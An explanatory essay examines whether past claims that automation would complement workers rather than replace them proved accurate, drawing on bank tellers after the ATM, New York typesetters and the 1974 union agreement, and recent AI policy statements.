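# How Reliable Have Claims Been That Automation Would Help Workers Rather Than Replace Them?

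## What is being claimed when an institution says a machine will help workers, not replace them?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have made two rival kinds of prediction about it. A replacement claim is a prediction that a technology will remove most of the jobs in an occupation. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) cites an early version of this idea from Thomas Mortimer, who believed in 1772 that machines could displace labour more or less permanently. A complement claim is a prediction that a technology will assist the workers in an occupation and leave their jobs broadly intact. Employers, professional bodies and governments have often made complement claims about new machines, and they now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). The accuracy of these claims can matter a great deal, because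 people choose careers and governments set retraining budgets partly based on them.

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration released its AI strategy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the introduction, three senior officials wrote that AI would improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". "Work" can mean several things here. A job is a bundle of tasks, such as counting cash or answering a customer's question, and an occupation is all the jobs of one kind in an economy. If the officials meant that people would keep all their present tasks, they contradicted themselves, because the plan also directs the Department of Defense to list workflows for automation and to hand each one over to AI permanently once the automation succeeds. If they meant that nobody would lose a job, it is hard to see why the plan funds "rapid retraining" for people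 who suffer "AI-related job displacement". They may have meant that the total number of jobs would hold up, or that pay would rise. Either could turn out to be true, but the officials named no occupation, year or point of comparison, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

### Five outcomes

A machine can affect workers in at least five ways. People may do fewer of the tasks, each unit of output may need fewer workers, total employment in the occupation may rise or fall, the people already in it may do well or badly, and pay may change. These effects need not change together.

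Nearly everyone accepts that machines will take over some of the tasks workers do. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), by six authors at Google and its parent company Alphabet, has a section headed "Technology tends to replace tasks, not jobs". The paper cites an estimate that AI could automate a quarter of all work tasks in the United States, and nearly half of those in administrative and legal occupations. A company can accept all of this and still claim that AI will help workers rather than replace them, because that claim is about what happens to jobs after some of their tasks are automated.

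Labour per unit of output usually falls as well, which is often why institutions buy the machine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most experiments in real workplaces have found productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent from AI, and controlled studies usually find 20 to 60 percent. A worker who produces 15 to 30 percent more per hour spends roughly 13 to 23 percent less time on each unit. Those experiments tested models from before February 2026, so the savings may well be larger now.

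Neither fact settles how many people the occupation will employ. During the nineteenth century machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, and yet the number of weaving jobs went up, as the economist James Bessen (2016) points out in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*. (Bank tellers, whose numbers also grew for some years after cash machines spread, are the usual modern illustration.)

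What happens to incumbents, the people already working in an occupation when the technology arrives, is a separate question from whether the occupation grows or shrinks. An employer can shrink a workforce by not replacing people who leave, so an occupation may decline steeply while hardly anyone in it loses a job. An occupation may also grow while its older members fail to learn the new skills. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used Swedish records to follow workers whose occupations shrank. They estimated that the decline reduced these workers' cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013 by no more than 2 to 5 percent on average. Part of the loss came from lower earnings while in work, and the rest from fewer years of employment and more time spent unemployed or retraining. An earlier version of the paper (2019) reported that workers who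 began at the bottom of their occupation's earnings distribution lost considerably more.

Pay can even move in the opposite direction to employment. David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared two American occupations that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) attributes the difference to which tasks computers took over. Computers took over mostly the simple parts of bookkeeping, and the remaining work was harder, so fewer people could do it and those who could earned more. Computers took over the more expert tasks of inventory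 clerks, which opened the job to people with less training and held wages down. Thompson gave MIT's business school the example of taxi drivers, whose detailed knowledge of local streets once set them apart.

Autor and Thompson found this pattern across about 300 occupations, though they acknowledge that another plausible explanation for the bookkeepers' case is that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Either way, it is hard to say whether the computer "helped" bookkeepers, because it raised the hourly pay of those who remained by 39 percent while the number of bookkeepers fell by 31 percent.

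### Why jobs can grow when each unit needs less labour

Employment in an occupation equals output multiplied by labour per unit of output. If a machine cuts labour per unit by 40 percent and output stays the same, employment also falls by 40 percent. For employment to stay the same, output has to rise by 67 percent (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67).

Whether customers will buy that much more depends largely on price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the simplest case. Labour is the only cost, wages stay put, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so that a 40 percent cut in labour per unit becomes a 40 percent cut in price. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If *e* stays constant over the whole price cut, purchases rise to 0.6^(−e) times their old level. Multiplying by the 0.6 of labour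 that each unit still needs gives

employment = 0.6 × 0.6^(−e) = 0.6^(1−e)

as a proportion of what it was before.

| Elasticity *e* | Output (before = 1) | Employment (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 1.29 |

The same machine, with the same labour saving, eliminates nearly a quarter of the jobs in the first row and adds more than a quarter in the last. Which row applies depends on customers, so even an engineer who knows exactly what the machine can do cannot tell.

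The elasticity of demand also changes over the long run. In American cotton textiles, output per worker rose almost thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies that the industry used more than three times as much labour by the end of the century. Bessen's explanation is that people who can barely afford one set of clothes buy much more cloth when it becomes cheaper, but once they have full wardrobes and curtains, they buy little more when the price falls again. Employment therefore rises for decades and then falls, even if the technology improves at a constant rate. A claim that the technology complements workers may be right for one generation of weavers and wrong two generations later.

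The formula is a simplification, and its assumption about costs matters most. If wages make up only half the price and other costs don't change, the 40 percent saving in labour lowers the price by just 20 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls to 0.84 of its old level instead of rising to 1.29. Keeping the number of jobs steady would require an elasticity of about 2.3. The result is the same if wages are the whole cost but firms keep half the saving as profit, which Hötte and colleagues note can happen where competition is weak.

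Other omissions can work in workers' favour. Technology may improve a product as well as make it cheaper, and may create new tasks. It also makes households richer, and the review *AI and jobs* (2025) observes that they are likely to want more health care, but not necessarily more cars or fridges. Hötte and colleagues reviewed 127 studies of industrialised economies and found more support for such job-creating effects than for replacement. However, Hötte and colleagues counted studies rather than jobs, and gains elsewhere in the economy may not help workers in the occupations that lost jobs. They found that low-skill, production and manufacturing workers had suffered.

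A machine can also help one occupation at another's expense, so a claim that it will help workers may hold for only some of the people in an office. In Bessen's data on American occupations since 1980, heavier computer use in an occupation was associated with employment growth of about 1.7 percent a year in that occupation, but occupations grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers. The net association was only 0.45 percent a year.

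Finally, the formula assumes that people will fill the new positions. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops this assumption and simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for openings. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts 29 percent more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. In a model economy of a few hundred positions, 21.6 fewer people had work, 13.0 because of reduced hiring and 8.6 because of layoffs. The loss nearly disappeared at elasticities of 4 and above. These results are simulated, not observed, and depend on how the model was built. They do show that the formula depends on people filling the new positions, which happened with looms but might not happen with a machine that can do the new job as well as the old one.

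### Forecasts, commitments and advocacy

A statement about machines and jobs can also be a forecast of what will happen, a commitment about what the speaker will do, or advocacy for what the speaker would like others to do. Politicians in particular switch between the three, often within one speech.

US Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 is a fair example of such claims. The Washington Times (2025) reported his forecast that AI "is not going to replace human beings". He also made a commitment that the administration would maintain an approach to AI that benefits workers. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce quotes Vance as also saying that AI would make workers more productive and that "we expect to reap the rewards with higher wages". These are two more forecasts, one about output per worker and one about pay, and the first could easily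 come true without the second.

A forecast is right or wrong depending on what happens. A commitment is judged by whether the speaker keeps it, and a kept promise can still have a bad result. For example, the White House could fund every retraining place in its plan and the jobs could disappear anyway. Advocacy states a goal, so it is neither true nor false, and later employment figures cannot refute it. The Singaporean minister Josephine Teo was advocating when she said in June 2026 that AI needs to "work in support of humans", as reported in *AI needs to 'work in support of humans'* (Chakraborty, 2026).

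A sentence worded as a claim about what machines can do may instead be advocacy about how they should be used. US Education Secretary Linda McMahon told reporters in August 2026 that AI in schools must have guardrails because "AI cannot replace a teacher in the classroom", according to Prokerala's *AI cannot replace teachers, says US Education Secretary* (2026). Her statement makes more sense as advocacy that schools should not let AI replace teachers, because there would be little need for a guardrail if AI were incapable of it. It would therefore be unfair to count the statement as a failed forecast if some school did replace teachers with AI.

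### Scoring a claim

To judge a complement claim fairly, one needs to know who made it and when, which of the five outcomes it is about, what period it covers, and what the outcome is being compared with.

The speaker matters because an employer controls some of what happens and a professional body controls very little, and because either may have reasons to reassure people. The date matters because only a claim made before the outcome can count as a prediction. Economists have written a good deal about why particular occupations survived automation, but explanations written afterwards are not evidence that anyone predicted it, and the cases that make a good story are not a random sample.

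The same claim can look true or false depending on the horizon, meaning how many years after the claim one judges it. Automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Americans took about another five decades to feel comfortable riding in one without an operator. A forecast in 1900 that elevator operators would keep their jobs would have looked accurate in 1930 and wrong by the end of the century.

Comparing the number of workers in an occupation before and after a machine arrives makes the occupation look better than it should if the whole workforce is growing. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year for twenty years, an occupation whose numbers stay level loses 18 percent of its share of employment. Comparing shares accounts for this growth, but it would be better still to compare employment with what it would have been without the machine. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate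 it, as Edin and colleagues did by comparing workers in declining occupations with similar workers in other occupations.

A much easier test to pass is whether the occupation still exists. Bessen took the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and looked for them in 2010, checking each case in which statisticians had renamed an occupation or merged it into a broader one. He could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator. This is strong evidence against the idea that machines commonly wipe out whole occupations, but the test is far too lenient for claims that machines will complement workers. His count excludes occupations that vanished for other reasons, such as boardinghouse keepers, whose customers went elsewhere, and telegraph operators, whose technology became obsolete. Fox News, relaying a Quartz article on the study, put these other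 losses at 32 occupations through falling demand and five through obsolescence, a distinction that may not have mattered to a telegraph operator. More importantly, an occupation can lose nearly all its members and still appear in the census, so the count also misses losses like those in American broadwoven textiles, where the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes that fall mostly to technology and changing demand, and partly to foreign trade.

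## Did bank tellers survive the cash machine?

The bank teller has become the standard example of a worker whom automation didn't replace. Automated teller machines (ATMs) dispense cash and take deposits, two of a teller's most common tasks, yet American banks employed far more tellers in 2006 than in 1970, the year after the country's first ATM appeared. People still use the example to make a point about AI, and Schickling's *Vanguard Chief Economist* (2026), a commentary by an economist at the investment company Vanguard, opens with it. But the number of tellers has fallen by 44 percent since 2006, so whether tellers survived the cash machine depends heavily on which end year one chooses. The story also comes largely from economists looking back, and few bankers seem to have predicted that teller jobs would increase.

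### What bankers said about tellers

Newspapers of the 1970s and 1980s quoted bankers on the cash machine fairly often, but the bankers mostly talked about customers and costs. They rarely mentioned what would happen to tellers, and when they did, they were not very reassuring.

In the mid-1970s Chase Manhattan opened a fully automated branch in New York's Grand Central Terminal. "Look, no tellers to get sick," a Chase official boasted to the Daily News, whose reporter concluded that the teller seemed to be a vestige of the past. A few years later Citibank's chairman, Walter Wriston, said in Time's *The Savings Revolution* that his machines were polite, bilingual and available all day "without coffee breaks". By 1983 Citibank was telling customers with less than $5,000 in their accounts to use the machines instead of human tellers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of two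 banks*. Bloomberg's *How the ATM Revolutionized the Banking Business* (2013) traces much of the early interest in cash machines to European bankers who worried about unions and rising wages, and who asked engineers for a way to hand out cash after hours.

Other bankers simply promoted the machines. California bank officials listed their speed, versatility and long hours in The Christian Science Monitor's *Automated teller wins kudos from bank customers* (1980). Five weeks later, in the same newspaper's *Depositors banking on machines*, the consultant Edwin Cox predicted that the United States would have 50,000 to 60,000 ATMs by 1985. His forecast was accurate, as estimates in April 1985 ranged from 49,000 to just over 58,000. Neither article includes a forecast of how many tellers banks would need.

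The closest thing to a claim that cash machines would complement tellers came from Joyce Harrison, who directed advertising at a California savings and loan association. Harrison said in the Los Angeles Times' *Banks Renew Effort to Quell Consumers' Aversion to ATMs*, in April 1985, that some customers would never want to use the machines and the association would always have to serve them. This implies that some tellers would stay, but Harrison gave no number, and the statement could be true of a bank with one teller per branch. It was also not meant to reassure staff. Only about a third of American cardholders were using the machines, and the association was offering a cruise to Ensenada as a sweepstakes prize to get more customers to try them.

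Predictions that the machines would eliminate tellers' jobs are not much easier to pin down. The financial software company MX (2020) says a 1973 New York Times article contained a forecast that ATMs would replace up to 75 percent of tellers, but it names neither the forecaster nor the year by which this would happen. More general fears about office work were common. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, recalled that some people had expected the computers of the 1960s to have dire consequences for clerical workers. Those consequences had not arrived, but the microprocessor had revived the fear.

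The best dated forecast came from the government's Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In a volume revised in 1971, it projected, under stated assumptions, that the number of tellers would rise from 225,000 in 1970 to 337,000 in 1980. The actual number in 1980 was 506,000. In *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, Carey and Kasunic attributed the error mainly to banking, which had grown much faster than the BLS expected. They found it odd that this happened just as people were announcing a "cashless society". The BLS had also expected tellers to become a larger share of the workforce in their industries. Had it assumed that staffing patterns would stay as they were in 1970, it would have projected only about 270,000 tellers.

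The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the institution with the clearest record, expected the number of tellers to grow, and it grew even faster than forecast. This was not quite a claim that cash machines would complement tellers, because the Bureau did not say the machines would cause the growth. About a decade later, its parent, the Department of Labor, was still optimistic. It expected 4.8 million new clerical jobs in the 1980s, including teller jobs, according to Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation*.

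### Cheaper branches and more of them

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) gives the explanation that made tellers a famous example. In its account, ATMs cut the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to operate, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number in urban areas rose by 43 percent. The work that machines could not do also became more valuable. Tellers who knew their customers could sell them loans and other profitable products, and banks came to treat them as part of a "relationship banking team".

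David Autor gives much the same account, which Oks (2026) quotes at length in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Autor adds that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches.

Both halves of the account are plausible. The arithmetic, however, does not produce a rise in employment. The number of urban tellers is the number of urban branches multiplied by the tellers in each, so Bessen's figures give

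1.43 × 13/20 = 0.93

or 7 percent fewer tellers than at the start. Many people who retell the story, Oks among them, begin with 21 tellers per branch instead of 20, and then the loss is 11 percent. To break even, banks would have needed 54 percent more branches on Bessen's figures, or 62 percent more if they began with 21 tellers in each. This is the same condition as in the employment formula, with branches in place of output. Demand for branches grew enough to make up for most of the labour saved in each one, but not for all of it.

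Bessen writes that teller jobs "did not disappear", which the figures support well enough. But he also writes that ATMs "increased the demand for tellers" and that the number of teller jobs did not fall as banks installed the machines. For that to be true, growth must have come from somewhere else. Some may have come from small towns and some from longer hours. In the Bureau's career handbook, the edition of *Tellers* with 2006 figures describes banks opening branches in grocery stores and shopping malls and keeping them open in the evenings and at weekends, which created part-time jobs in particular. The urban figures may also be unrepresentative of the country. Around 2010 the United States had more than 90,000 bank branches and 560,000 tellers, or about six per branch, less than half of Bessen's urban average for 2004.

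A bigger difficulty is that most of the growth in teller jobs came in the 1970s, when there were hardly any cash machines. By the Bureau's counts, banks added 281,000 tellers between 1970 and 1980, and only about another 100,000 between 1980 and 2006. (The 1980 and 2006 counts come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough.) When Citibank began its big push in 1977, most customers at a branch in Queens preferred to wait for a human teller, according to a newspaper report that Oks cites. The country had about 20,000 ATMs at the start of 1981. The cost of a machine transaction didn't fall to about that of using a teller until that year, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Funds Transfer Technologies and Services* (1982). Since ATMs saved banks little or nothing before then, they can't have paid for the branches that banks opened in the 1970s.

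Nearly three-quarters of the growth in teller jobs between 1970 and 2006 therefore came before the ATM could have had much effect on them. The Ford School at the University of Michigan gives a higher figure for 1970, just under 300,000 tellers, which lowers the fraction to about two-thirds. While the number of ATMs rose from roughly 100,000 in 1990 to some 400,000 by 2015, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015), the number of tellers was fairly stable by comparison. Tellers' share of American employment fell from about 0.52 percent in 1980 to 0.32 percent in 2016.

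### Were the branching laws responsible?

Banks may have opened more branches because the law began to allow it. American states had long restricted where banks could open branches, and banks faced further limits when they crossed state lines. Governments loosened these rules during the 1980s and 1990s, while cash machines were also spreading. In *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan say that deregulation and the mergers and acquisitions that followed enabled the long expansion of branches. They do not mention cash machines as a cause.

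The number of branches had also been climbing for decades before cash machines were common. In the mid-1970s, before the machines were widespread, a spokesman for the American Bankers Association told the Daily News that banks had put so many branches in shopping centres because customers wanted speed and accessibility. That explanation has nothing to do with cheaper staffing.

State branching laws also limited where banks could put ATMs, because federal courts had ruled that an ATM was itself a branch, as the Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1982. Oks states the opposite, that banks could use ATMs to get around the restrictions because the law did not treat them as branches. Oks may have a later period in mind, but the government report is the better authority for the early 1980s. It implies that looser laws would have encouraged both machines and branches, so a rise in both would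 partly reflect deregulation and would not prove that one caused the other.

This doesn't rule out Bessen's mechanism. A bank that is free to open branches will open more of them if each needs seven fewer tellers. But *Toil and Technology* leaves out the law, and national totals can't show how much the machines and the law each contributed. A better test would compare states that loosened their branching rules at different times while banks in all of them were installing machines.

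A researcher who judged the cash machine in 1995 could easily have concluded that it was replacing tellers. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, described an industry managing growing assets with fewer workers after a decade and a half of failures and mergers. *Moths to the Flame*, a book from the 1990s, put the loss at almost 180,000 tellers between 1983 and 1993, or more than a third of them. That figure is hard to believe as a count of all tellers, because it would leave fewer than 360,000 in 1993, whereas later BLS figures imply about 545,000 in 1997. The book may have counted a narrower group, such as full-time tellers.

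The shift towards selling is better documented. The Bureau's handbook described banks training tellers to spot customers who might want other services. Ken Justice, an executive at PNC Bank, told Marketplace (2017) that conversations with customers were now about marriages, houses and retirement. The shift did not make tellers well paid. In 2010 the median teller earned $24,100 a year, 71 percent of the median for all occupations, and the job still required about a month of training.

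### The official projections since 2006

The Bureau's later projections for tellers went wrong in the other direction.

| Period | Tellers at start | Projected at end | Later counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–80 | 225,000 | 337,000 | 506,000 (1980) |
| 2006–16 | 608,000 | 689,000 | 502,700 (2016) |
| 2010–20 | 560,000 | 567,300 | 502,700 (2016); 339,200 (2025) |
| 2016–26 | 502,700 | 460,900 | 339,200 (2025) |
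| 2025–35 | 339,200 | 294,500 | |

In the 2006 edition, the Bureau expected the number of tellers to grow by 13 percent over ten years, but it fell by 17 percent. The Bureau's economists wrote that telephone and internet banking was spreading rapidly and would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run". They correctly identified the cause of the decline, but thought new branches would outweigh it for another decade.

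The 2012–13 edition of *Tellers* added mobile banking to the list and noted that some areas already had plenty of banks. It projected that teller employment would grow only 1 percent between 2010 and 2020. For that to happen, banks would have had to add about 65,000 tellers in the four years after 2016. There were only 339,200 tellers in 2025, so the projection was almost certainly much too high.

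Rieley (2018) recalled in *In the money*, a BLS article on jobs in finance, that people had expected ATMs to put tellers out of work, but the number of tellers had instead grown by 11.6 percent between 1997 and 2007. He took this as a lesson that automation does not always harm employment as people anticipate. Still, he thought computing had advanced enough that losses should now be expected, and he reported a projected fall of 8.3 percent by 2026. Teller jobs did fall, but by 2025 banks had already cut nearly four times as many as the Bureau had projected for the whole decade.

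In *Tellers* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects teller employment to fall a further 13 percent by 2035, for two reasons: customers visit less because they can deposit cheques by phone, and new machines let each teller serve more people. Some of these machines are video kiosks, through which one teller can serve customers at several branches. Others are "enhanced" versions of the ATMs that supposedly spared tellers, and can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit money.

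### The phone and the branch

Oks, a blogger, argued in March 2026 that economists had ended their account of bank tellers too early. The ATM took over tasks inside a branch, but a bank could find other work for its tellers as long as customers kept coming in. The smartphone let people bank without going to the branch, and once they stopped going, banks had little reason to keep a teller there to sell them a loan. Oks concludes that a technology displaces workers when it makes the surrounding way of doing business unnecessary, and that automating individual tasks usually doesn't displace them.

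The Check 21 Act of 2003 helped make it possible to deposit a cheque by phone, according to Brookings. Apple introduced the iPhone four years later, in 2007. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent, by Oks's account, and Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Its chief executive called the iPhone a "game changer", although online banking had existed since the 1990s.

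Narayanan and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. They divided branches into ten groups by how readily depositors moved their money when interest rates changed. In the most recent period, banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the most rate-sensitive group and less than 2 percent in areas with less sensitive customers. Rate-sensitive customers tend to be younger, better educated and quick to take up mobile banking. Phone location data also show that visits to branches fell steeply between 2019 and 2021, and banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020 alone.

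This fits Oks's argument, though it suggests that phones may hurt branches in two ways. They save customers a trip, and they make it easy to move savings to a bank that pays more interest, which makes the old bank's branches less profitable even if people still visit them.

Branch closures can account for a little over half of the fall in tellers. The country lost roughly 20,000 branches from a peak of a little over 90,000, or about 22 percent, while the number of tellers fell by 39 percent between 2010 and 2025. If each branch had kept its six tellers, the closures would have removed about 125,000 of the 221,000 jobs lost. The rest disappeared because the remaining branches employed fewer tellers, about five each. These figures are rough because the branch count stops in 2023 and some tellers work for credit unions. Fewer visitors may also explain much of the remaining loss, but so may better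 machines, which would be ordinary automation of tasks.

Oks's dates are also open to question. Oks rules out the 2008 financial crisis as a cause because teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. But the Bureau's totals fell from 608,000 in 2006 to 560,000 in 2010, before many people banked by phone. Some of the early losses may have owed more to the crisis, or to banks having opened too many branches, than to the iPhone. In March 2015, the month Bessen's article appeared, the blog Econlife (2015) was already reporting that branches were at a ten-year low and teller numbers were falling.

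Oks's counts of tellers also differ greatly from the Bureau's, largely because they cover only full-time workers. Oks gives 332,000 in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. In 2010, 27 percent of tellers worked part time, which would leave about 409,000 full-time tellers out of the Bureau's 560,000. Part-time work explains around two-thirds of that year's gap. The remaining 77,000 probably reflect different surveys, since a household survey counts people, while the Bureau's totals count jobs.

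Oks's figure also falls faster than the Bureau's, dropping 29 percent between 2010 and 2016 compared with 10 percent. If part-time work explained the whole difference between the two series, more than half of all tellers would have been part-timers by 2016, which is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's statement that most tellers work full time. The total counts are the safer guide to the size of the occupation, though both series show a steep decline.

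### Vance's version

Vice President Vance told the story when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him in an interview about people becoming obsolete because of AI. Vance recalled "very stark predictions" in the 1970s that hundreds of thousands of tellers would lose their jobs. Instead, he said, "we have more bank tellers today than we did when the ATM was created". He added that they were more productive and had "pretty good wages".

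Oks replies that there are now far fewer tellers. Vance's comparison may still be literally correct, since the Bureau counted 225,000 tellers in 1970 and 339,200 in 2025, and even the Ford School's higher figure for 1970 is below the present total. But the comparison leaves out the rise and fall in between. There are a third fewer tellers than in 1980, when banks had barely begun to rely on the machines, and 269,000 fewer than in 2006. Tellers' share of American employment has also fallen, from 0.29 percent in 1970 to about 0.2 percent now, if total employment is close to the 168 million that the Bureau projected for 2026. If the current projection is right, by 2035 there will be fewer tellers than the Ford School's figure for 1970, and even Vance's literal claim will be wrong by that measure.

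The median teller earned $43,030 in 2025, 16 percent less than the $50,980 median for all occupations. In 2010 the gap was 29 percent. Tellers' relative pay has improved while their numbers have dropped, much as happened to bookkeepers. Banks may have kept the people who could do the harder work, but they may also have had to pay more to fill a job that many people leave.

President Obama made the reverse mistake in June 2011, when he used the ATM as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers. ATMs had not reduced the number of tellers below its 1980 level, but that number had been falling for several years when he spoke. Although he was wrong about the ATM's past effect, he happened to describe the following decade more accurately than the economists who corrected him.

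### The verdict at 10, 25 and 45 years

A prediction in 1970 that the cash machine would leave tellers' jobs broadly intact would have looked right in both 1980 and 1997. The number of tellers more than doubled between 1970 and 1980, although the machine had little to do with it. BLS figures imply that there were about 545,000 tellers in 1997, even though many people in the industry believed the number was falling. Around 2015 there were still more than twice as many tellers as in 1970, but the number was back to its 1980 level and falling.

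The claim holds up less well if it dates from 1980, when banks were starting to install the machines in large numbers. There is no good count of tellers for 1990, and accounts from that period are gloomy. The number of tellers was a fifth above its 1980 level in 2006, about 25 years later, but a third below it after 45 years.

The narrow claim that the ATM would not eliminate tellers holds up over all these time spans, since most of the later fall in teller jobs has other causes. But a young person choosing a career would have wanted to know whether machines of any kind would leave the job intact. Someone who became a teller at 20 in 1980 would have turned 65 in 2025, after 25 years in a growing occupation and 20 in one that lost over two-fifths of its jobs.

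Few tellers stay that long, however, which has probably softened the decline. So many retire or leave for other work that the Bureau expects banks to hire about 26,800 tellers a year over the coming decade, even as the occupation shrinks by about 4,500 a year. Banks can therefore make most of their cuts by not replacing tellers who leave. Even between 2016 and 2025, when about 18,000 teller jobs disappeared each year, many of the losses may have been vacancies that banks never filled.

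## What happened to typesetters and telephone operators?

The United States still has more than 300,000 bank tellers, but hardly anyone there now makes a living setting newspaper type or connecting local telephone calls. Both occupations took decades to shrink, and for much of that time the number of jobs gave little cause for worry. New York's newspapers promised jobs to particular typesetters while openly preparing to do without typesetting, whereas telephone officials mostly based their assurances on growth in the number of calls.

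### From metal type to film

Until the 1880s, compositors set newspapers by hand, picking metal letters one at a time from a case and adding thin spaces until each line filled the column. After printing, someone had to put every letter back. The Linotype, which the New York Tribune began using in 1886, replaced most of this work with a keyboard. As the operator typed, the machine assembled a row of brass moulds and cast the whole line in hot metal. An operator could set type several times as fast as a hand compositor, and nobody had to sort the letters afterwards because the metal could be melted down and reused.

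The Linotype could easily have ended the trade, but union printers got the job of operating it. Members of New York's Typographical Union No. 6, or "Big Six", were the first people to use one, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019), an essay on one of the union's work rules. Printing was also growing quickly, and typesetters were still numerous enough in the 1960s to shut down the city's newspapers. A forecast in 1886 that the Linotype would leave printers with plenty of work would have looked right for most of a century, though older compositors who couldn't learn the keyboard may still have lost out.

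The union also protected work by contract. Advertisers often sent newspapers copy already set in type, and union rules required the paper's own printers to set it again. The printers then melted down the duplicate. This practice, which they called "bogus", lasted for over a century. It gave the publisher nothing, but it kept up the hours of work each page of advertising required.

Publishers looked for ways to produce newspapers without typesetters well before they had computers. In the late 1940s, the New York Times and other Manhattan dailies rehearsed for a strike by producing pages on Vari-Type machines, typewriters whose output was good enough to photograph for a printing plate. According to Time's *The Press* column, the Times hired 350 typists and other extra help at about $20,000 a week, and printed a few hundred copies of a 48-page paper without any printers. It looked almost the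 same as the regular edition. The International Typographical Union (ITU), the printers' national union, promptly made Vari-Type a major issue in its negotiations.

Phototypesetting replaced metal type with letters exposed onto photographic paper or film, which a worker cut into strips and pasted onto a page for the camera. At first somebody still had to retype the reporter's text, much as a Linotype operator did. But once reporters and editors worked at computer terminals, their words could go straight to the phototypesetter. Retyping had been the core of the Linotype operator's job, so cheaper typesetting and demand for more pages no longer created work for operators.

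### The New York agreement of 1974

Big Six, the New York local of the International Typographical Union (ITU), struck in December 1962, with automation among the issues, and New York went without most of its major newspapers for 114 days. The ITU asked printers across the country to vote on a levy to support the strikers, according to a chronology in the Daily News. The settlement did not let publishers automate freely. The Times wanted to begin computerised typesetting in 1964, but the following year the newspapers bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation.

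In this period, the union held that printers should share in the savings. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the local's leader, Bertram Powers, demanded half of whatever the paper saved in wages. Time's *Unions* reported that the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, called this an "enormous tribute" and got rid of the computer. Journalists were almost as alarmed as publishers, because their own union feared that more papers would have to close. By blocking the machine, the printers may have protected their jobs while endangering other people's, and perhaps eventually their own if the newspaper failed.

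By the early 1970s the machines had improved a great deal. The website History of Information recounts that in September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a printing trade show and see the latest phototypesetter. When he asked a salesman whether it was worthwhile, the salesman replied that it was worthwhile enough to make unionised printers irrelevant. According to the same account, Big Six struck the Daily News in May 1974 and found that the paper could print two million copies a day without them. The salesman had a reason to exaggerate, but the strike suggested that he was not far wrong.

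The publishers and the union agreed on a contract on 29 July 1974. It let the newspapers automate typesetting as fully as they liked in return for guaranteeing the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The contract ran for eleven years, but the job guarantee was for life. Union members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41. Time's *The Press* column said at the time that it would "radically shrink" one of the country's oldest and most powerful craft union locals.

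The most likely reason publishers gave so much to printers they could already do without is that they wanted the union to lift its limits on automation. The 1965 concession restricted what newspapers could install, and a publisher who ignored it risked a long fight with the union. In return for the guarantee, publishers gained the right to automate everything, and the cost of the guarantee would fall each year as printers retired or died.

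The Times produced its last issue with Linotypes on 2 July 1978, almost exactly four years after the agreement. It had 160 of the machines and switched to phototypesetting the next day.

The guarantee protected particular printers, and neither side expected the occupation to survive. A printer who was 30 in 1974 could have kept a job until turning 65 in 2009, even though the Times stopped using Linotypes in 1978. The guarantee did nothing for teenagers who hoped to become printers, or for typesetters elsewhere in the country unless their own union could win something similar, and some newspapers had already broken their unions. The agreement shows that an employer can protect its current workers while ending their occupation, but it covered fewer than 2,000 people in a city where printers were unusually powerful.

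### The move to graphic design

In the mid-1980s, desktop publishing let people set type on an ordinary office computer. Before then, graphic designers marked up a manuscript with the typeface, size and spacing they wanted, sent it to a typesetter and waited for proofs. With layout software and a laser printer, they could do the typesetting themselves and see the finished page at once.

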